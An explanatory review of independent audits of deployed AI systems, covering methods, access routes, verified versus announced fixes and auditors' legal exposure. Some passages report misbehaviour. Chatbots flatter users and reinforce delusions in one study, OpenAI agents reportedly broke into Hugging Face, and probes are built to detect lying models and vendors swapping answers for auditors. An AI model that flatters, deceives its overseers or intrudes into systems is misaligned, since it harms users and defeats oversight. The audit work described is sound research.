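# Independent academic audits of deployed AI systems: how they are done and whether they lead to fixes

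## What an outside audit is and what counts as a fix

In an external audit, people independent of the company that makes or uses an AI system test it against a stated expectation, in order to hold someone to account. University researchers do much of this work, alongside journalists, campaigning organisations and some regulators. They have tested commercial software that transcribes speech, analyses faces, screens job applicants and answers questions, mostly after the product was in use and mostly without the company's help. Some of these audits led to real changes in the product, but for many others nobody has recorded any effect.

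An outside audit can target either a vendor or a deployer. A vendor builds the system and sells it or offers it as a service. A deployer uses a vendor's system on people, such as an employer that screens applicants with software it bought.

### What makes an audit external

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, law firms, consultancies and others, and defined audits to distinguish them from other research that measures AI systems. Under this definition, an audit must be independent, meaning that the assessors work separately from the team that built the system. It must have a named target, ideally a deployed product, though a widely used open-source model can also qualify. The auditor must measure the target against some expectation, which may be as loose as a published principle or as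 exact as a numerical threshold. The audit must also aim at accountability, so that its result can inform a judgement with consequences. The definition excludes studies of fairness in the abstract and papers about bias in a toy model that the researchers trained themselves.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit more broadly, as any systematic evaluation of an AI system against predetermined criteria. Under both definitions, a company can audit itself, so whether an audit is external is a separate question. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor external if it has no contractual relationship with the company under audit, and internal if it does.

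That test groups a consultancy hired by a company with the company's own testing team. The consultancy is often called a "third party", but Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that its work may not count as external oversight, because the company under audit pays for it. A company that pays for an audit also tends to have other powers over it. In one commissioned audit of a hiring vendor that Birhane and colleagues examined, the vendor also defined the scope of the evaluation. Employees face limits too. Raji and colleagues cite researchers at a large AI company whose employer blocked them from publishing criticism of its language models.

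Internal audits have one large advantage, which is that staff can read the source code, inspect the training data and test a system before it has harmed anyone. But companies rarely tell outsiders what their internal audits found, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard these audits as credible. External auditors can publish what they like, but they have poor access to information and little legal protection, and they face attacks on their methods once the results are out.

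Researchers differ on which borderline cases count as external audits. Verma and colleagues count the European Union's notified bodies, which member states designate to check high-risk AI products, as external auditors. Birhane and colleagues class the "independent auditors" who check large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act as internal. Audits by academics are not always external either. Many of the prominent academic papers in Birhane and colleagues' survey were collaborations with large technology companies, usually about those companies' own systems.

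### From landlords to algorithms

The method is older than AI. In the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), those groups had to rely on persuasion, and they used information to persuade. Scholars and community groups ran the first paired tests of housing agents in the 1950s.

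*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes how a paired test works. Researchers draw a random sample of advertised homes. For each advertisement, they match two trained testers, for example one white and one Black, and assign them similar incomes and household circumstances so that both qualify equally for the home. The testers contact the agent separately, usually in random order, and ask about the same advertisement. Each then independently records what the agent offered and how the agent behaved. A difference within one pair could be due to chance, but several hundred pairs can show a pattern.

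In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) extended the method to a national study. Wienk, Reid and colleagues (1979), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets*, report that about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped for advertised housing in 40 metropolitan areas. Saltman (1979), in *Housing Discrimination*, reports that the study cost $1 million and followed seven years of audits by local volunteers, and describes it as a baseline for measuring later change. HUD ran further national studies in 1989, 2000 and 2012. Across the four studies, Oh and Yinger find that agents became less likely to withhold an advertised apartment from Black customers, but the steering of Black homeseekers away from white neighbourhoods appears to have increased.

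Researchers in Britain extended paired testing to hiring around 1970. Later studies often replaced the testers with written applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, each under either a very white-sounding or a very African-American-sounding name. The white names drew 50 percent more callbacks. Written applications have a statistical advantage because a researcher can randomly assign the name on a résumé but not the race of a tester. However, these correspondence tests record only the employer's first reply. Social scientists still tend to reserve the term "audit study" for field experiments of this kind, and Gaddis (2017) defines it that way in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*.

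*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) extended this kind of audit to software, proposing that researchers test internet platforms the way housing researchers had tested landlords. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosing the code would settle much, because programmers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate and harmful behaviour may appear only when an algorithm runs on particular data. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending inputs to a platform and observing what it returns. Sandvig later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that housing audits work even though the testers never see inside the landlord's brain.

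Besides reading code, the 2014 paper set out four designs:

- asking users what a platform showed them;
- sending it repeated automated queries;
- creating false accounts that software operates, known as sock puppets;
- paying or recruiting real people to act as testers.

Sandvig and colleagues observed that housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an audit of an algorithm nearly always concerns one named company. They expected such companies to fight back. Because the company is named, researchers can also ask afterwards whether it repaired its product, which they could not do after a survey of anonymous landlords.

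### Black-box access and the error gap

An auditor in the housing tester's position has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model, its code or its training data. For many commercial systems, auditors get this access through an API, the interface that paying developers use to send inputs to a vendor's model and receive its outputs. In Penn Engineering's interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa says that people under financial audit have to hand over their records, whereas AI auditors typically work from the outside without the company's cooperation.

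Black-box access allows two different measurements. The first, the paired-input test, comes directly from the résumé study. The auditor sends the same input twice with one feature changed, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer, because the finding is the difference between the outputs. The second measurement needs a test set, a collection of inputs whose right answers the auditor knows. The system's error rate is the share of these inputs it gets wrong. The error gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the error rates of the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

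An imaginary service sorts voice messages into complaints and other calls. An auditor sends it 500 messages through the API, 400 from native speakers and 100 from second-language speakers.

| Speakers | Messages | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Second-language | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| All | 500 | 30 | 6% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 94 percent accuracy even if its system misread messages from second-language speakers six times as often as those from native speakers (18 percent versus 3 percent). The 15-point gap can also mislead on its own, because it would disappear if an update raised the native speakers' error rate to 18 percent, which would help nobody. Auditors therefore need to report each group's error rate along with the gap. Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis services, broke down its results by group.

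Vecchione and colleagues stress that poor accuracy for a group is a different problem from the discriminatory treatment that social scientists set out to detect. A paired-input test can reveal such treatment by showing that a system reacts to a name. An error gap is also a defect, because it means the product works worse for some people, whatever the reason.

### Whose finding it is

Suppose a bank buys the message-sorting service and automatically closes every message the software doesn't label a complaint. The vendor built a model that misreads 18 percent of second-language speakers, and the bank chose not to have employees check the results. Either company could reduce the harm, the vendor by improving the model and the bank by adding a human check, but each has an obvious reason to blame the other.

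When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face-recognition product, Amazon objected that the testers had not used the 99 percent confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The testers replied that they had used the default setting, 80 percent. Vecchione and colleagues conclude from this dispute that audits are most useful when they assess a system under the conditions of its actual use. That seems right, but auditors then have to find out what those conditions are, and they can't learn that from an API.

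Some fields split testing between the vendor and the deployer. Crime laboratories use software to interpret mixed DNA samples, and its output depends partly on choices the laboratory's analyst makes, such as how many people contributed to the sample. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer validates the software and each laboratory must then validate it again before using it in casework. In hiring, New York City's Local Law 144 requires the company that uses a tool to publish an audit, even if another company built the tool.

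### What can follow, and what counts as a fix

A fix is a change to the system, or to its use, that reduces the harm the audit measured. Companies respond to audits in several other ways, and outsiders can check some responses much more easily than others.

| Outcome | What happens | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | The vendor alters the system so that it errs less | Error rates, by repeating the audit |
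| Withdrawn product | The vendor stops offering the system or one feature | Whether the API still answers the request |
| Limit on use | The vendor or deployer rules out certain customers or purposes | Little through an API; contracts and actual practice matter |
| Settlement or penalty | A company pays or accepts terms under legal pressure | The published terms, which do not show whether errors fell |
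| Statement only | The company disputes the finding, apologises or promises to act | Nothing yet |
| Nothing | The company neither replies nor changes anything | Whether the errors persist |

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes sanctions as tools for bringing about updates to the system, which is a reason not to treat a penalty as the strongest of these. A company can pay a fine and leave its model unchanged, or repair the model without any sanction.

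There is little evidence of any kind of outcome from academic audits. Birhane and colleagues describe their impact as "often unclear", with media coverage and only occasional reforms to the target system, even though they counted press attention to an overlooked harm as an impact. Their survey may also have missed effects that came later. Audits that publicly named their targets and that the press, activists or regulators then took up tended to bring the most observable changes.

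A fix is *announced* if only the vendor says it has happened. It is *verified* if an outside re-audit, which repeats the earlier audit by the same method, shows it. Suppose the vendor of the message-sorting service announces that errors for second-language speakers have fallen from 18 to 5 percent. The auditor sends the original 100 messages again and counts 9 errors. This verifies a fix that halved the error rate, but it doesn't confirm the vendor's figure of 5 percent. The vendor didn't necessarily lie, since it may have tested different messages. If the auditor had counted 18 errors again, the fix would have been announced but not verified.

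A re-audit cannot say why the errors fell. Vendors update their models for many reasons, and the improvement might have come without the audit.

The distinction also applies to friendly arrangements. Metaxa recalls a lawyer whose firm was negotiating a settlement with a social media platform over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The platform had told him it could neither reduce the bias nor track improvement. Metaxa told him improvement was possible and described the evaluations he should ask the company to provide over time. This was sound advice, and such evaluations are far better than a promise, but if the company runs them on itself, they still amount to an announcement until someone outside repeats them.

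Paperwork can look like verification when it is not. Jin and colleagues studied five laboratories' validation reports on DNA software and judged that all five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard. The standard was meant to make such reports set limits on the software's use wherever testing exposed failures, but none of the five did so.

A verified fix also addresses only the harm the auditor measured. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" when tested by the ACLU's method. Even if that were true, it would not address the lawsuits over where the company got its photographs.

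## Choosing a target and a route of access

Auditors usually choose a target and a route of access together, because they cannot test every important product from outside. *Gender Shades* tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, chosen partly for their market share and partly because all three sold an API with the function under study. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) examined advertising to minors on TikTok, where the default feed depends on an algorithm rather than on a user's contacts. EU regulators had already opened proceedings against TikTok.

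Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that they concentrate on a few platforms, on Western countries (above all the United States) and on English-language material. Researchers anywhere can open these platforms, so access doesn't explain this skew. The skew also limits how far the findings apply elsewhere, because the same algorithm selects from different material in another country and may behave differently there.

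Regulators and trusted third parties typically see more of a system than outside researchers do, according to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists six methods a regulator could use to inspect a platform, and outside researchers use versions of most of them. Their main routes are these:

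| Route | What it reveals | What it leaves out | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an API as a developer | How the model answers chosen inputs | The product built around the model | The vendor, by closing the account or retiring the model |
| Simulated user accounts | What the product serves to a controlled profile | Whether real people get the same | The platform, through bot detection and its terms of service |
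| Data donated by users | What real people received | Why they received it | Users who decline, or the platform |
| Published source code | Which mechanisms exist | Settings, models and data outside the release | The company, by not publishing |
| The vendor's own records | Real decisions about real people | Whatever the vendor withholds | The vendor, unless the law compels it |

### Posing as a developer

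A *carrier-puppet* audit differs from a sock-puppet audit in that the researcher poses as a developer rather than an end user. The researcher opens an account, sends inputs to the API and records the outputs, as a company building an app on the model would. The developer is the "carrier" because the model's errors reach users through the developer's app. Gender Shades used this method. Urman and colleagues found the term "carrier puppet" confusing, since the researchers do the work themselves, and call the method "repurposing" instead.

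An API test queries the model directly, without going through an app. The auditor can choose every input, repeat the test cheaply and attribute errors to the vendor's service. But a deployer may add a confidence threshold, a filter or a human check, which the test would miss. In the message-sorting example, an API test would reveal the model's errors but not the bank's decision to close messages without a human check.

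For face analysis, the API is a product the vendor sells. Chatbot companies offer both an API and a chat app, and the two can behave differently. In spring 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways, covering seven systems and nine standard tests (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. The ranking of the systems also changed, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 to 91.5 percent) but lower in the app (90.8 to 93.9 percent), so an auditor who had used only the API would have recommended the wrong one to app users.

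Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added publicly circulating versions of the hidden instructions that chat apps place before a user's message, but the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning also had little effect. They could not confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model, so differences between versions may explain some of the gap. Either way, an auditor can't rely on the API score to describe the app.

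No standard correction would solve the gap between API and app results, because it can go in either direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, using another AI model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. Each pairing of model and access route had only 14 conversations and the human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used. When they retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so an API audit needs to report the test date as well as the model name.

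Even the form of the answer can differ between the app and the API. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, compared the two and reports that every GPT-5.4 response in the app opened with a short preamble that the API version lacked.

### Simulating users

Auditors can test what a product serves its users by creating accounts that act as users. Solarova and colleagues set up pairs of TikTok accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, matched by gender and interest. On the first day, software established each account's interest, for example by searching for makeup videos, watching them to the end and liking them. Each account was then active on TikTok for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, through connections in Germany so that EU law applied.

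The researchers found no sign that TikTok matched formal advertisements to the minors' interests, a practice EU law prohibits. TikTok did match promotional videos from influencers and brands to those interests, but such videos fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement. The researchers could not have found this through an API, because it depends on how the whole recommendation system uses a person's history.

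The pairing helps isolate the effect of age, but the sample is only six accounts. They were shown 7,095 videos, but what each account watched influenced what it saw next, so the videos are far from independent observations. The accounts also used only the desktop website and signalled their age only by a date of birth, whereas a real teenager gives a platform many other clues.

Testing a chat app this way is slow. Wang and colleagues paid for subscriptions and limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, to stay within the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. At that rate, one pass through the 28,659 questions in six of their tests would take about 24 days, so they used 858 of them. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy and paste messages into ChatGPT by hand. Platforms can detect and suspend automated accounts, and their terms may forbid automation even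 for research.

### Collecting data from real users

Volunteers can give researchers their chat histories, screenshots or a record of the posts and advertisements they saw. These records reflect years of personal history, which a new account lacks. They can also show how often a problem reaches actual users if the volunteers resemble the wider population, but people who volunteer for research often don't.

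Researchers have little control over the differences between people who donate data. If two volunteers see different job advertisements, the cause might be their age, their location or something they searched for last year, and the researcher can't change one of these while holding the others constant. Asking volunteers to run the same search from their own accounts restores some control. Researchers can also use simulated data to isolate a cause and donated data to see whether it matters in practice.

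Recruiting volunteers also takes time and money. So does protecting their data, because chat histories can contain private information about them and other people. A platform can obstruct the work by blocking the collection software or redesigning the pages the software reads.

### Reading published source code

Black-box tests can show that a system treats people differently, but usually not why. Source code might show why, but researchers have rarely been able to read it. One exception is X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated release, which has about 615,000 lines of code.

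The auditors began with the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, checking that the current product reaches each piece of code. They recorded 13 dead ends, where the tracing led to something missing from the release. Some components were fully inspectable, such as a rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old. For others, the code showed the logic but not the settings, only a call to an outside service, or only a name.

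The ranking formula shows why the gaps matter. A model predicts the probability that a user will like a post, reply to it or engage in some other way. The code multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

X's code release includes neither the model that produces the probabilities nor the weights X uses in production. All 30 weights in the published code default to zero, which would give every post a score of zero. Readers can see that X's system predicts replies and likes, but not whether X values a reply more than a like.

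Bekavac and Mayer had the same difficulty with paid verification. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying "Blue" accounts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, but X no longer uses those multipliers. The ranking model still receives an author's paid status, but nobody outside X can tell whether it raises or lowers a post. The code can also attach 13 pieces of information from X's language model, Grok, to each post, including whether the post is spam. The release omits Grok's instructions and the definition of spam, and doesn't show whether X has switched this feature on.

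The release also contains old code that could mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings in code from 2023 that the product no longer runs. If they hadn't checked whether the code was still in use, they would have reported gaps in a system X had already replaced.

AI has made it easier to read code on this scale. Bekavac and Mayer used Claude models to trace references through the release and then verified the claims themselves. The larger obstacle is that X decides what to publish and when. In March 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, said the algorithm would be updated every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository received only two substantive updates after its first release. X published a separate, rewritten repository in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Outsiders also can't confirm that published code is the code a company runs.

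### Getting the vendor's own records

Researchers can use a vendor's records to answer questions that they can't answer from code. For example, X's production settings would show which weights it uses, and one hiring vendor has given researchers records of its real decisions about applicants. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers who reach a dead end request the specific data they need, which EU law may allow approved researchers to do.

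Companies that cooperate may set conditions, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They saw far more than an API would have shown them, but they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that data supplied by platforms may not match what users see.

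### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Auditors often ask for deeper access to a model, and companies resist. Goyal and colleagues measured how much such access adds compared with data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (the size of the program that analyses them). They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors on three tasks.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a sufficiently large probe, more queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor can estimate the difference from the outputs alone, and the main source of error is chance. Suppose a hiring tool accepts half the applicants from each of two groups. If an auditor tests 50 applicants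 per group, the standard error of the measured gap (roughly, the typical error due to chance) is 10 percentage points. With 5,000 per group, it falls to 1 point.

Access mattered far more in the second task, detecting a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data or compute they had. They improved when given the model's raw score and internal layers.

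In the third task, the probes had to detect lies told by four large language models. Without access to the models' internals, they scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to more layers added little. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds.

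Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for auditors should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose, since auditors can sometimes trade one for another. Their exact figures may not carry over to commercial products, because the first two tasks used very small models and the third used a prepared set of lies. Still, an auditor who wants to measure a gap between groups should probably seek more test inputs before asking for access to the model's internals. The second task also shows a weakness of black-box audits. A vendor that recognised an auditor's account could substitute better answers, and the outputs alone might not reveal the substitution. Repeating some queries from an account not linked to the auditor would offer some protection.

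### Naming one vendor, several or none

An auditor can publish results without naming the companies. This reduces the risk of a dispute and can still show that a problem affects a whole industry, as the housing studies did. But customers can't tell which product to avoid.

Auditing a single named company makes it answerable for the result and lets the auditor spend the whole budget on one system. But the company can reply that its competitors are no better, and the audit provides no evidence either way.

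Naming several companies in an audit could create competitive pressure. If one company repairs its product, the others look worse for doing nothing, and customers can compare them on the same test. Gender Shades named three companies, and all three released new versions within seven months. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but nobody had run the same test beforehand on similar companies that the audit left out, so the effect of competition can't be separated from the effects of publicity or of improvements already under way.

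A fair comparison also requires testing each company's products under similar conditions. Wang and colleagues tested products from three companies but declined to rank the companies because they had used different kinds of subscription and different numbers of accounts. If an auditor can afford only a fixed number of queries, dividing them equally among three vendors makes the standard error of each result about 73 percent larger than if all the queries went to one.

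## Legal risks and rights of access for auditors

An auditor outside the company usually tests a product on the company's computers and under its terms of service. Those terms often ban automated data collection and fake accounts, which many audits depend on. In the United States, a company that objects to an audit can bring several kinds of legal claim and can also close the auditor's account without going to court.

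| Ground | What the auditor must have done | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-misuse law | Entered a computer system without authorisation | A civil suit or criminal charges |
| Contract | Broken terms the auditor agreed to | A suit for damages, or a court order to stop |
| Copyright law | Bypassed a technical lock on copyrighted material | Usually a civil suit |
| The company's own rules | Anything the company objects to | A suspended account |

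### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It penalises anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and companies can sue. Because the Act doesn't say what makes access unauthorised, for years researchers couldn't tell whether breaking a website's terms of service was a federal crime.

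Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers went to court over this question. They planned to create tester profiles on housing and job websites, then automatically search for homes and apply for jobs to see whether the sites discriminated by race or gender. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the CFAA. Otherwise, he wrote, the law risked turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The ACLU, which had represented the researchers, quotes this passage in its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research, and other courts don't have to follow his reading of the CFAA.

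The Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had broken his department's rules by using his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

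In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't cover scraping (automated data collection) of public profiles, even after LinkedIn objected. The judges compared what the Act prohibits to breaking and entering. The ruling protects researchers who study public websites, but it is less help to auditors of chatbots or APIs, which usually require an account.

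An older Ninth Circuit ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is less favourable to auditors. Power Ventures had its customers' permission to use their Facebook accounts, but the court held that the company acted without authorisation once Facebook had told it in writing to stop. If that principle applied to audits, an auditor who continued after a vendor's written demand to stop could be committing a computer crime.

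Amazon relied on that precedent in a suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's systems, citing "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation after Amazon's cease-and-desist letter (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges regarded the assistant as a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon. The appeals court left its August ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

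The ruling matters to auditors because some of them give volunteers a browser extension that records what a platform shows them. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, Jake Karr, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, calls the decision a win for independent research. If the volunteer is the one accessing the platform, the university that wrote the extension has a good defence. But the judges limited their decision to the facts before them. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman says that a software provider could still be treated as the one accessing the platform if it helps its users enough, and that nobody yet knows how much help is enough. He also asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. A research team might therefore reduce its own legal risk but leave its volunteers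 open to lawsuits.

These cases make most API audits fairly safe under the CFAA. A researcher with a paid account has permission to use the service, and after *Van Buren* it is hard to argue that sending unusual inputs makes that use unauthorized. A researcher who opens a new account after the company has suspended the old one is probably at much greater risk, because the company has expressly withdrawn its permission.

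### Breach of contract

The narrowing of the CFAA did not change contract law. According to Goldman, the Ninth Circuit noted in the Perplexity case that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. After hiQ won in the appeals court, a district judge still found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it in December 2022.

A company that wants damages for breach of contract must normally show that the breach caused a loss the other side could have foreseen. This is the main dispute in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The Center (CCDH), a nonprofit, published research on hate speech and misinformation on X, based partly on scraped posts. X sued in 2023, arguing that the scraping broke its terms and that it lost millions of dollars when advertisers left after reading the research.

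At a hearing, X's lawyer said it was not up to CCDH to decide when to ignore the terms for "a higher cause", as Courthouse News reports. Judge Charles Breyer replied that X hadn't mentioned data security when it estimated damages in its complaint. He dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that the suit "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as quoted by the EFF, a digital-rights group that supported CCDH in court.

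X appealed. Its lawyers argued in a filing that Breyer had turned a "vanilla" contract claim for economic losses into a defamation claim X had never made, according to MLex's summary in *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's case page, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, lists the appeal as awaiting a decision.

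X's argument has some force, since a good reason for breaking a contract doesn't usually excuse the breach. But scraping public posts did little obvious harm to X by itself, and the advertisers were reacting to what CCDH wrote. If X wins on this point, any vendor whose terms prohibit testing could try to recover sales it lost because of an audit's accurate findings. CCDH could win without making such terms unenforceable, because the court could reject only this kind of damages and still let companies seek others, such as the cost of overloaded servers.

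In another case, a judge dismissed X's contract claim against Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools. According to Courthouse News, the judge wrote that selling such tools "is not inherently fraudulent", though X may take reasonable measures to protect its property.

Lawsuits can deter research even when the company loses. A 2023 survey of 167 researchers, cited by the ACLU, found that researchers had cancelled, paused or redirected more than 100 studies of X. More than half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them. X had also ended free access to its data earlier that year, so fear of lawsuits can't account for every disrupted study.

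### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In the round that ended in 2024, petitioners asked for another for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, which would have included tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs.

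Researchers said they needed the exemption because the law protected them less than people who look for security flaws. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, made this case to the Copyright Office in HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024). They cited the many signatories of an open letter as evidence that unclear protection was likely to discourage good-faith work. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, also supported allowing the research.

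Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendations in full in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters. But she found that the problems researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports. She suggested that legislators or another agency address them.

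Her decision therefore didn't make AI audits illegal. Section 1201 would seldom apply to an auditor who sends ordinary inputs through a paid account, because that doesn't bypass a digital lock. Perlmutter's reasoning also suggests that an exemption would have done little for such an auditor, since a vendor could still have closed the account or sued over its terms. The law is less clear for researchers who try to defeat a model's safeguards, and they would have gained more from a clear exemption.

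The U.S. Copyright Office's next round of exemptions is under way. The Office asked for petitions by 24 August 2026 and issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Until the round ends, AI researchers can rely only on the existing exemptions.

### Losing the account

A company can stop most audits simply by closing the auditor's account. The best-known case involved New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook by distributing a browser extension that let volunteers share the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook threatened legal action and, in August 2021, disabled the accounts of researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy.

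Facebook cited users' privacy and its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which required it to control outside access to user data. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to the company that the settlement did not prevent "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest", according to the ACLU. Facebook's privacy concern was plausible in general, since data-collecting extensions can expose people who never agreed to take part, but the letter contradicted its claim that the settlement had left it no choice.

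AI companies have also cut off people who tested their products, or threatened to. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him after he began posting the results, according to his article with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *IEEE Spectrum* (2024). He opened new accounts to continue, and Midjourney closed those too. In September 2024 *Ars Technica* reported that OpenAI had sent emails threatening to cut off users who asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning. One of those users managed an AI bug-bounty programme at Mozilla.

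Companies' abuse-detection systems may not distinguish an auditor from an attacker, because both send many odd or provocative inputs. An auditor who loses an account partway through can't complete the measurement. A suspension after publication prevents the original team from repeating the audit to see whether the vendor fixed the product, although another team can do so if the first one has published its inputs and methods.

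### The European right to data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to obtain data from the largest online services, which US law does not. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Checkbox* that the DSA imposes basic duties on all online intermediaries and the strictest duties only on "very large" platforms and search engines. Only services in this top tier have to give researchers data under Article 40. A service enters the tier when it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it.

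For data that isn't public, a request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, either in the country where the platform has its EU base or in the country of the researcher's institution. For Meta, Google, TikTok and X, the EU base is Ireland, so the Irish regulator makes the decision.
2. The regulator checks the applicant. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
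3. It also checks the project, which must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to elections, children or fundamental rights, or the platform's efforts to reduce them. The researcher may request only the data the project needs.
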